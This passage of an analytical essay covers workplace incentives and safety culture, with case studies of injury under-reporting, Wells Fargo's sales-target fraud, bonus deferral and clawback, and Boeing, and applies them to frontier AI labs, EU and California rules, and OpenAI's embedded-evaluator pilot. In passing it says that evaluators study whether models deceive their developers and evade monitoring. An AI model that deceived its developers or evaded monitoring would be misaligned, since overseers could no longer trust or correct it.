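Under-reporting of injuries is well documented. *Under-reporting of Work-related Disorders in the Workplace* (Pransky et al., 1999) surveyed workers at three industrial sites. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, although 30% had lost time or worked under restrictions because of one. One obstacle to reporting was managers' desire for a record of no injuries. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) studied 38 contractors at a construction site. Those with a poor safety climate left 81% of eligible injuries out of their official records, compared with 47% for those with a good one. Neither study isolates the effect of prizes, but both show that official injury counts can be far too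 low.

Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) reported that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, recommended rewarding workers for identifying hazards or helping to investigate near misses. It suggested modest rewards, such as T-shirts for members of safety committees. A 2016 rule banned retaliation against workers who report injuries, and OSHA warned that withholding a prize because someone reported an injury could violate the rule. In 2018 the agency clarified that prizes for low injury rates were generally lawful if the employer took steps to keep people reporting. It suggested that employers also reward workers who identify unsafe conditions and check whether staff feel free to report.

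An AI lab that paid a bonus for every year without a serious incident would invite the same concealment and would barely reward care. If a careless lab has a 5% chance of a serious incident each year and a careful one has a 2.5% chance, the careless lab's staff would collect the bonus in 95 years out of 100, and the careful lab's staff in 97 or 98. Even over ten years, the careless lab would have a 60% chance of avoiding a serious incident, compared with 78% for the careful one. Small rewards for describing a hazard avoid this problem, provided somebody checks that the hazard is real.

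### How Wells Fargo's sales targets produced false accounts

Wells Fargo, an American bank, rewarded sales rather than safety, but few companies have published as much about how sales targets lead to misconduct. In September 2016 it agreed to pay $185 million in penalties over about 1.5 million bank accounts and 565,000 credit cards that customers may not have authorised. Its independent directors then hired a law firm, which conducted 100 interviews and searched 35 million documents. The bank published the findings in its *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017).

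The trouble started with the sales goals, which leaders of the branch network raised each year. Their plans were known as "50/50 plans" because the leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. Each year's target built on the previous year's sales, including accounts that nobody used, so a region that had sold many unused accounts had to sell even more of them to show growth.

The bank passed sales pressure down to staff through daily rankings. Reports compared districts, and staff could check their own scorecards at any time. Every January the bank raised daily targets for a campaign called Jump into January, and some bankers held back accounts in December so that they would count in the new year. Some managers called branches several times a day to ask about sales.

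The bonuses were small. In early 2012 a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Over a quarter of 60 working days, the extra $550 comes to a little more than $2 for each additional sale. Performance ratings mattered more. After 2010 the bank tied them to sales goals too, so a banker who missed the target could get a bad review as well as lose the bonus. The bank often promoted the bankers who sold the most, and they then managed others the same way.

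Some employees responded by opening accounts without permission, and others opened accounts for family members. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts, and the manager's husband had 21.

The bank tried to measure quality, mainly by tracking how many new accounts customers put money into. Staff gamed this measure too, by moving a customer's money into the new account for a while or using their own, a practice the bank called simulated funding. When customer surveys began to count, some staff entered false phone numbers so the bank could not reach unhappy customers. One regional head told a manager to stay just above the minimum funding rate of 87.5%, because insisting on better accounts would reduce sales.

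| Measure | Early figure | Worst figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts that customers put money into | About 90% (2005) | Below 80% (2012) | Above 95% (2016) |
| Allegations of sales misconduct per quarter | 288 (spring 2007) | 1,469 (late 2013) | 958 (early 2016) |
| Resulting dismissals and resignations per quarter | 61 (spring 2007) | 447 (late 2013) | 162 (early 2016) |

Allegations can rise because more people speak up, as with Edmondson's nurses, and these allegations peaked just as a newspaper exposed the practices. But the share of accounts with money in them fell during the same years, then recovered as the bank eased its targets and watched sales more closely. Together, the two trends are good evidence that the targets caused much of the misconduct.

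### Why dismissals did not stop it

Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 people for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016. Its leaders knew that the bank was dismissing roughly 1% of branch staff for this each year, and took the figure as proof that the other 99% were honest, although it included only the people who got caught. The bank also kept its sales targets, so new staff still had to choose between missing them and breaking the rules.

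Blame fell mainly on branch managers and the staff below them. From 2011 to 2015, only nine people above branch manager lost their jobs after misconduct investigations. Senior leaders had been warned years earlier. A 2004 internal memo projected 680 cases of sales gaming that year, up from 63 in 2000. Also in 2004, the future head of the branch network wrote that it was "asking for trouble" to pay a team for daily sales alone.

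Employees who broke the rules mentioned sales pressure far more often than bonuses. They may have preferred blaming their bosses to admitting they wanted money, but the size of the bonuses makes their account believable. The directors' account also deserves some caution, since they were judging a failure that happened under their oversight. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), one leading adviser to shareholders recommended voting against all twelve continuing directors. American Banker's *Report that cleared Wells Fargo board of misconduct gets a second look* described later scrutiny of the report. These doubts mostly concern what the directors knew, and affect the evidence from the branches much less.

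The bank abolished its product sales goals in late 2016 and introduced bonuses based on customer service. A frontier lab would be in a similar position if it disciplined engineers for skipping tests but never asked whether its launch dates left time to run them. If several teams skip the same test, the lab should check the schedule before blaming individuals.

### Paying bonuses later, and taking them back

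Wells Fargo's directors also took more than $180 million from senior leaders. John Stumpf, the chief executive, gave up $41 million in shares he had not yet received, and the bank recovered $28 million it had already paid him. The directors could do this because much of his pay arrived years after he earned it.

Banks adopted such arrangements widely after the 2008 financial crisis. Previously, a trader could collect a bonus for a profitable year and leave before the loans behind the profit went bad. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, a body of financial regulators from large economies, recommended that banks defer a substantial part, such as 40 to 60%, of senior staff's bonuses for at least three years. Britain later made its most senior bankers wait up to seven years for their bonuses and allowed banks to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them. In 2025 its regulators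 shortened the wait to four years.

Suppose an employee earns a $100,000 bonus for work done in 2026, the company defers 60% of it, and serious harm from that work comes to light in the middle of 2028:

| Payment date | Amount | What the company can do in mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | $40,000 | Ask for it back |
| Early 2028 | $20,000 | Ask for it back |
| Early 2029 | $20,000 | Cancel it |
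| Early 2030 | $20,000 | Cancel it |

Cancelling the last two payments is easy because the company still holds the money. Recovering the first two, which is clawback in the strict sense, may require suing someone who has paid tax on the money and spent the rest. If the harm appears in 2031, clawback is the only option left.

### Does deferral make bankers more careful?

The best direct evidence comes from a laboratory experiment published by the Bank of England in 2018. Misa Tanaka and colleagues had volunteers choose between safer and riskier investments under different bonus rules. Capping the bonus, or taking it away after bad results, reduced risk-taking when the bonus rose in proportion to performance. The effect weakened when people had to reach a high target before they earned any bonus. Review grades at technology companies set similar thresholds. However, volunteers playing for small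 sums may not behave like bankers, and the experiment could not show what happens over seven years.

Theoretical support for rules that defer pay is mixed. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) found that moderate deferral rules improve risk management only under certain conditions, and that very strict ones make it worse. One reason for caution is that employers can redesign the rest of the contract. Staff also value money less when they have to wait for it, so employers have to offer more.

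Evidence from the credit crisis suggests that long-term shareholdings are not enough. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) found no evidence that banks performed better when their chief executives' interests were closely aligned with those of shareholders, and some evidence that they performed worse. The chief executives had not sold their shares before the crisis and lost enormous sums, so they apparently did not see the danger. Stumpf's case looks similar, since he had $41 million at stake while the false accounts multiplied and still believed that a few bad employees were to blame.

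Deferring pay can therefore discourage people from taking risks they know about, but it does little about risks they have convinced themselves are not real. At a frontier lab, it might stop an engineer from hiding a bad test result. It would not help much if the whole team sincerely believed the model was safe.

### What the expert panel found at Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Congress then ordered a review of the company's safety culture by outside experts. From March 2023 to February 2024, the experts read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and held over 250 interviews with employees of Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report* contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

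The panel saw a "disconnect" between senior managers and everyone else on safety culture. Many employees did not know what the company's safety programmes were for. Boeing had run a confidential reporting system called Speak Up since 2019, but staff doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to take concerns to their managers. Nobody consistently recorded those concerns, and people who filed formal reports often did not learn the outcome.

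Managers who decided pay and promotions could also be asked to investigate safety reports, including those from their own teams, so some employees hesitated to report problems. The panel was particularly concerned about the more than 1,000 Boeing employees who approve designs and carry out inspections on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised this group to make it more independent, but the company could still retaliate through salaries or the rankings that decide who goes on unpaid leave first. An internal evaluator at an AI lab is in much the same position if a product manager influences their rating.

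The panel calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4% of the 2022 bonus award. The long-term pay scheme also required executives to complete safety training, but Boeing measured training by who had finished it rather than what they had learned.

The panel relied mainly on interviews, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them guarded. The panel could not measure how much the culture affected any aircraft. But the complaints about reporting came from several sites and job levels, and the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations (FAA, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024).

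### Safety's share of the bonus rose, then fell

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Two months later Boeing told employees that safety and quality would decide most of the annual bonus in its commercial aircraft unit. According to Aviation News Online's *60% of Boeing annual incentive payout to be based on safety* (2024), they also had to complete new safety and quality training to get any bonus at all. A year later the company changed the formula again:

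| Bonus year | Who it covered | Financial results | Operational goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Commercial aircraft unit | 75% | 25%, including quality, employee safety, climate and diversity |
| 2024 | Commercial aircraft unit | 40% | 60%, all on safety and quality |
| 2025 | More than 100,000 employees across the company | 80% | 20%, on safety and on carrying out major programmes |

Boeing's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), its report to shareholders on governance and pay, says the company plans to keep the 2025 structure for 2026.

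Even the 60% weighting gave engineers only a modest incentive. The Columbian reported that the target bonus for Boeing's unionised white-collar staff was 5% of pay in 2023. If that target stayed the same, safety and quality would be worth 3% of pay under the 2024 formula and at most 1% under the 2025 one. One engineer's careful work would also barely affect the score, for the same reason as at Facebook.

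The chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, has more influence over the score, but little of his pay depends on it. His total target pay for 2025 was $22 million, including $17.5 million in long-term share awards. The operational goals accounted for $600,000 of the total, or 2.7%. That is more than the 1.25% that Microsoft tied to security for its own chief executive, but part of the $600,000 depends on keeping programmes on schedule.

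Boeing argues that its financial measures also reward safety, because poor quality delays deliveries and costs money. This is partly true. Executives' performance-based share awards for 2023 to 2025 paid nothing, partly because the slowdown after the door accident hurt the company's cash flow. But they would also have paid nothing if the whole loss had come from a strike or a badly priced defence contract, both of which contributed. Ortberg joined too late to hold any of these awards.

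His predecessor, Dave Calhoun, received no bonus for 2023, though Fortune (2024) valued his pay that year at $32.7 million, mostly in shares. Boeing also cut the value of executives' 2024 share awards by 22%, matching the fall in its share price since the accident. This stopped executives from receiving extra shares because of the lower price, but did not reduce the number they would otherwise have received. If a share falls from $100 to $78, an award of $780 buys the same ten shares that $1,000 would have bought before.

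### What had changed at Boeing by 2026

Boeing chose better measures than a count of accidents. It developed six with the FAA:

- how proficient employees are at their tasks
- hours spent correcting faults that escaped an earlier check
- parts shortages from suppliers
- hours of rework per aircraft
- unfinished jobs when an aircraft leaves the factory
- "ticketing performance", a further check on the production system

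The amount of unfinished work is especially informative. When a part is late, a factory can move the aircraft along and do the missing work later, out of sequence. Boeing calls this "traveled work", and AJOT reported that it had contributed to the door accident. By early 2026, Boeing reported 75% less traveled work on the 737 than in March 2024, and 60% less on average across its commercial programmes. Rework had fallen by 60%, and defects in 737 fuselages from its main supplier had fallen by 45%.

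These are large improvements in things that people can count and inspect, but they do not prove that the bonuses worked. Boeing had also added inspections, simplified thousands of work instructions, retrained staff, changed its chief executive and bought the supplier. It measured improvement from March 2024, just after the accident, when performance was unusually bad. The published totals also do not show whether progress slowed once safety and quality counted for less of the bonus.

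The FAA's influence may have mattered more than the bonus. Boeing and the FAA used the six measures to decide when Boeing was ready to build more aircraft each month, so a manager who wanted to increase production first had to reduce unfinished work. In the multitask model, safety work then helps shipping instead of competing with it.

Directors judged the safety measures as a whole, without fixed weights. This makes it harder to game one number, but it also makes the award hard to check. The overall score for 2025 was 131% of target, and every top executive got the same individual score of 100%. The measures also included the rate of recorded employee injuries, which again risks paying people for not reporting injuries.

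Boeing's July 2025 change to individual reviews may prove more useful. Staff who receive individual scores are now assessed more on how they worked than on what they delivered, and the score multiplies their bonus. Boeing also surveyed its whole workforce twice that year, and about 80% took part each time. A high response rate is weak evidence that people trust Speak Up, so Boeing would need to ask them directly and publish the results.

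An AI lab could copy the measure of unfinished work by counting the required tests that were incomplete, or had unexplained results, when a model moved to the next stage of development. The number would be available within days of each decision, and an auditor could check it against the records. If managers could not start the next training run until the number fell below a set level, they would have a reason to give people time for testing.

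### Could an AI lab defer pay?

Deferring pay suits AI development in one respect, because harm may appear long after an engineer has finished the work or left the company. Companies can delay payment until after someone leaves. Calhoun could not collect one $21 million award until he left Boeing, and then only in ten annual instalments. But a rival can weaken the incentive by replacing the pay a recruit loses. When Boeing hired a new chief financial officer in 2025, it paid him $7 million to offset shares that his previous employer had clawed back. Nothing in Boeing's account suggests that he had done anything wrong, but a lab competing for star researchers could make the same offer to somebody who had.

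Deferred pay also has to be very large to deter engineers from taking risks that rarely cause harm. Suppose skipping a test improves an engineer's rating and earns them an extra $10,000, with a 1% chance that it causes harm the lab later traces to them. If they have $60,000 of deferred pay at risk, their expected loss is only $600. The lab would need to be able to cancel $1 million for the expected loss to match the gain.

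Few companies could defer a cash bonus that large, but OpenAI's average stock-based pay is already on this scale. Making some unvested shares depend on safety conduct would have far more effect than adding a safety bonus, which an employee with millions in shares might hardly notice. This condition would also give the company a dangerous power, which it could use to keep staff quiet, as OpenAI's old exit agreements show.

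In a large team, it is hard to decide who should lose the money. Suppose 200 people build a model, each has $1 million in unvested shares, and the lab will cancel all the shares after a serious failure. An engineer whose shortcut raises the chance of failure by 0.01 percentage points faces an expected loss of $100, while the other 199 people together face an expected loss of nearly $20,000. Team members therefore have good reason to check one another's work, but also to conceal a failure together, like factory workers with a team prize.

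Punishing only the person responsible would avoid this if the lab could identify that person. A failure may involve an engineer who chose a wrong setting, a reviewer who missed it and a director who refused to move the deadline. The setting will be recorded under the engineer's name, but there may be no record of the director's pressure, so blame will tend to fall on junior staff, as it did at Wells Fargo. People who expect an investigation may also write less down.

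Boeing's policy lets the company recover pay from executives who negligently supervise someone whose violation compromises safety. Wells Fargo's directors were more lenient with senior leaders who had tried in good faith to challenge the sales goals. A lab could combine the two by cancelling the shares of anyone who hid a result, falsified a record or overruled a written warning without giving reasons, while protecting anyone who reported the problem or made an honest mistake. People outside the product team should decide each case.

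Such a rule could apply before any disaster happened. If auditors checked one in twenty required tests and reliably caught omissions staff had concealed, the chance of losing the shares would rise from 1% to 5%, and putting $200,000 at risk would offset the $10,000 gain. The lab would need to hold back the shares only until the audit was finished, which might take months rather than years.

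## Outside rules and checks on safety culture

A lab can audit its tests and survey its staff, but outsiders have little reason to believe the results unless someone independent can check them. Lawmakers in Europe and California have therefore written rules on how labs treat staff who raise concerns. A campaign group grades labs partly on their whistleblowing policies. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work on its premises.

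### A healthy risk culture, according to the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how to do this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code as voluntary but also a minimum standard of practice.

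In one measure of the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The measure lists seven signs of such a culture as examples, so a company need not show all of them.

| Sign of a healthy culture | Evidence a company could offer | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff | Recordings of talks to all staff | Staff may have seen the same leaders overrule an evaluator |
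| Staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk | Minutes that record objections | Minutes omit what nobody dared to say |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risks and biased assessments | Pay rules and reporting lines for evaluators | Their promotion may still depend on a director with a launch date |
| In anonymous surveys, staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework | Survey scores | The most frightened people may not answer |
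| Staff use internal reporting channels and the company acts on reports | The number of reports and the share it has closed | A company can close a report without fixing anything |
| Staff hear about the whistleblower policy every year and can easily find it | A web page and a record of yearly emails | Receiving a policy is not the same as trusting it |
| Nobody retaliates against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks | A record with no proven complaints | Victims may be afraid to complain or unable to prove the reason for a low rating |

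The item on incentives comes closest to performance reviews, but it seems to apply mainly to staff who assess and reduce systemic risks. It probably doesn't cover an engineer on a product team who notices an odd test result, although that engineer's rating may depend far more on launches.

To check this item, a regulator could ask a company for the last ten times an evaluator's findings delayed a release, and for those evaluators' ratings before and after each delay. The regulator would have to choose the cases, because a company could always find a few careful people it had promoted.

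Under the last item, a bad evaluation is a form of retaliation, along with dismissal and demotion. If a manager drafted a good rating and lowered it a week after the employee contacted a regulator, the two drafts would be more informative about retaliation than a record with no complaints.

Counts of internal reports are ambiguous, since a rise can mean that staff have become more honest, as Edmondson found among nurses. A regulator would learn more by picking a few reports at random and finding out what happened to each fault and to the person who reported it.

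METR (2025) used the Code to draw up a model safety framework, which includes promoting a healthy risk culture as one of many headings. A template like this helps a company cover everything, but a competent lawyer could write the section on risk culture without talking to any engineers.

### Who signed, and what the Commission can enforce

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the culture measure. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

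artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can comply with the Act without following the Code. Signing is simpler, because regulators will normally accept that a company following the Code meets the matching duties in the Act. Meta, which has not signed, still has to manage systemic risks, but it has not promised to look after its risk culture.

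Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or order a company to withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or up to $6 billion for a company with revenue of $200 billion. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

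However, the Commission would impose such a fine for a breach of the Act, which does not mention risk culture. A signatory whose evaluators were afraid to speak could argue that it had met its legal duties by other means. The Commission does not appear to have published any decision about a lab's culture in its first four months of enforcement. If it does, the issue will probably have come up during an investigation of something more concrete, such as a late incident report.

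### What an 80% survey result can hide

The survey result looks the most objective of the seven signs. Suppose a lab with 4,000 employees announces that half of its staff answered the survey and that 80% of those feel comfortable raising concerns. Then 1,600 people answered favourably, 400 answered unfavourably and 2,000 did not answer.

If none of the 2,000 people who didn't respond feels comfortable, true support is only 1,600 out of 4,000, or 40%. If all of them do, it is 3,600 out of 4,000, or 90%. The survey alone cannot narrow this range. Someone who doubts that the survey is anonymous has a good reason to ignore it, so it is a poor assumption here that people who don't respond resemble those who do, though pollsters often make it.

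A higher response rate narrows the range considerably. If 95% of staff answered and 80% of them were favourable, the true figure would be between 76% and 81%. A cheaper remedy is to have an outside firm contact 100 of the 2,000 employees who did not answer, chosen at random. If all 100 answered and 60 were favourable, the best estimate for the whole company would be 70%, give or take about five points. Some of them would refuse again, which would widen the range, but it would still be far narrower than 40% to 90%.

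Even if every employee responds, a survey's overall score can hide a problem in the team that matters most. If everyone in a 30-person evaluation team went from comfortable to frightened, the score for all 4,000 employees would fall by less than one point. The lab could publish results for each team, but in a team of five, people might guess who had complained. A sensible compromise would be to give small teams' results only to an outside checker.

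### California's protection for staff who report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, contains the most specific American rules on staff who report AI risks. A developer of frontier models may not punish a "covered employee" for disclosing information, or use a contract to prevent the disclosure. This protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53.

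An employee may take a concern to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If a punished employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform directors every quarter.

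These rules leave large gaps. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes most product engineers and all contractors. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so a flaw that might cost customers $300 million does not qualify.

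SB 53's list of people an employee may tell also leaves out journalists and outside evaluators, so a researcher who shares a worry with METR gets no protection from the law. This gap is significant because OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals partly concerned contact with an evaluator.

The right to report breaches of SB 53 may be the more useful one in practice. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. If a lab promises a certain test in its framework and a team skips it, a covered employee can report that without having to show that anybody might die. Unfortunately, this also gives the lab a reason to promise fewer tests.

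California has an older law that protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation, but much careless AI development is legal. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, regulates frontier developers in a similar way but has no matching rules for their staff. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act that would also cover contractors. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

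### Europe's broader law

Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. It bans retaliation such as withholding a promotion or giving a negative performance assessment. Once workers show that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that it acted for a different reason. Workers may also go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.

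A European engineer whose performance rating drops after reporting a problem is thus in a stronger legal position than a Californian one. But the problem must be a breach of the law, not just a reckless plan, and a researcher employed in San Francisco may struggle to rely on European law at all.

Neither law helps much with ordinary disagreements. An engineer who argues for three more weeks of testing is usually not reporting a legal violation or a specific catastrophe, and a manager who then gives that engineer dull projects for a year probably hasn't broken any rule.

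### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies twice a year. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts assessed the companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Three of the four indicators for governance and accountability concern whistleblowing: whether the company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth covers the company's structure and mandate.

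The institute also sent the companies a questionnaire with 16 questions about whistleblowing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists the four companies that did not reply.

| Company | Governance grade | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C− | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | No |
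| Z.ai | F | Yes |
| xAI | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | No |
| Mistral | F | No |

Mistral signed the entire European Code and still received an F, so a signature evidently counted for little with the experts.

Meta's case shows why the experts looked beyond written policies. Its whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the Future of Life Institute concluded that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute told Meta to bring its culture into line with its policy. The experts could see the problem because the dispute was public. If Meta had instead given the person bound by the agreement a poor rating and waited for them to leave quietly, the experts would probably not have found out.

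Grading from the outside generally favours a lab where nobody dares to object over one that tolerates loud critics, because public criticism gives reviewers more to mark down. The experts worked from public documents, press reports and the companies' own answers, and had no access to ratings, promotion decisions or internal complaints.

The July grades are also partly out of date, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's C therefore does not reflect the October dismissals or the new access for evaluators.

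Each expert decides how to weight the indicators, and the institute averages their grades. If one of the seven experts raised a company's grade from a C to an A, the company's average would rise by about 0.29 points, roughly the difference between a C and a C+. Small gaps between companies therefore mean little, though the gap between Anthropic and xAI is too large to explain this way. The institute also gives companies credit for answering its questionnaire and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. Those indicators belong to a different area but affect the overall grade.

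### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Evaluators who work inside a lab should be able to see more than those outside it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research centre GovAI, proposed giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Assessments would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating disagreements.

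OpenAI announced a more modest version on 16 November 2026. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study questions such as whether models deceive their developers and whether monitoring would catch them doing it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. Transluce planned to spend six weeks, starting in early December.

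**Talking to employees.** Apollo may speak to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, NPR reported. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people. That helps an assessor who knows whom to ask for, but it does little for a worried engineer who wants to approach an assessor without the company knowing.

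**Attestation.** Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information (an attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can publish that finding. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it may not repeat what the engineer said.

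This has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong and gossip is poor evidence. But the request itself may expose the source. If OpenAI approved eight people for interviews and only two of them knew about the monitoring gap, the company could quickly guess who had talked.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of what happens when an outside assessor and an AI developer disagree. Transluce says disputes over access or redactions go first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive its full, unredacted findings.

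Transluce calls the committee independent, but *OpenAI Report Card* points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business. The appeal can still have an effect because directors can overrule executives, but most members of the committee's parent board are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

**Conflicts of interest.** Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company could use this power to keep out people who might cause it trouble, though nobody has reported that OpenAI did so.

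Goodfire's position is less clear-cut, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The prospect of a job at a lab creates a subtler conflict, because evaluators and labs recruit from the same small group of people. Mikita Balesni, for example, was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI. An evaluator who hopes to make the same move may hesitate to write a harsh report. OpenAI's protocols include disclosures of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which should reduce the temptation to soften a report if the periods are long enough.

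### Apollo's complaint

The arrangement was under strain within three weeks. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had planned to look at training, evaluations and OpenAI's internal use of models. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called the claim a mischaracterisation.

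Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right about the scope. But it is encouraging that Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and has now used that right while its staff still depend on OpenAI for access. An ordinary consultant would have had to stay silent, and readers of the final report would not have known how little the consultant had seen.

### Could assessors see reviews or retaliation?

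The terms published so far probably don't allow the four organisations to check a developer's safety culture. All four are studying models and the systems that monitor them. Their announcements mention training data, test results and safety documents, but not performance ratings, job ladders or complaints from staff. If an approved employee told Apollo that they had been denied a promotion for objecting to a launch, Apollo would need either records it has no agreed access to or an attestation from the company accused of retaliating.

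Access to ratings would help, but numbers alone would rarely settle the matter. Suppose 30 engineers formally raised concerns last year and 10% of comparable staff get a low rating. About three of the 30 would get one by chance. Six would look bad, but chance alone would produce six or more about 7% of the time. An assessor would also have to read the six files, compare drafts of each rating and talk to the managers involved.

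A future assessment could cover this without much difficulty. The assessor might choose ten launches that somebody tried to delay, find out who objected, and follow those people's ratings, share awards and projects through the next two reviews. Staff would also need a way to contact the assessor without going through the company.

### Is it worth letting outsiders in?

The best reason for outside checks is that labs cannot credibly vouch for themselves. A company that has frightened its critics into silence will issue much the same statement as one that has treated them fairly. Koch took OpenAI's October dismissals as proof that leaving AI companies to police themselves is dangerous. The facts of those dismissals are still disputed, but the dispute strengthens the case for an outside check, since an outsider with access to the records could have resolved much of it.

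Testing a finished model is no substitute for outside checks on a developer's safety culture. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It added that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. Apollo stands to gain from more work for evaluators, but its point about timing is hard to dispute. Specialists widely supported outside scrutiny before any of these incidents. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts, found that 62% to 87% favoured third-party audits before release, depending on the type of risk.

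Critics can fairly object that outside checks produce paperwork. A company can publish a whistleblower policy, email it to all staff and record that they opened it without changing how managers react to bad news. Two of the four governance indicators in the AI Safety Index assess the policy itself, so a company could probably improve its grade just by having a good lawyer redraft the policy. If safety staff have to gather the evidence, they will also have less time for safety work.

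Outside assessors should demand fewer documents and check a few decisions thoroughly. Reading the full history of five delayed launches might take an assessor two weeks and require a day of each team's time. These records would be harder to produce for show than a policy, because people created them before they knew anyone would check.

Labs also worry about their secrets, but GovAI argued that having assessors work inside the lab allows stronger security controls. Transluce's staff will use devices that OpenAI provides on site. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is standard practice for security flaws, which hackers could exploit, but it makes less sense for a finding about retaliation, which they could not.

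Some of the restrictions go beyond security. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though a model can do damage long before its release. OpenAI's board committee will still read those results.

Secrecy is a weaker objection to checks on how a lab treats its staff than to checks on its technology. An assessor doesn't need to see code or unreleased models to find out whether people who delayed launches were later promoted. The sensitive material is personal information, which a lab could protect by replacing names with numbers and having the assessor read the files on its premises.
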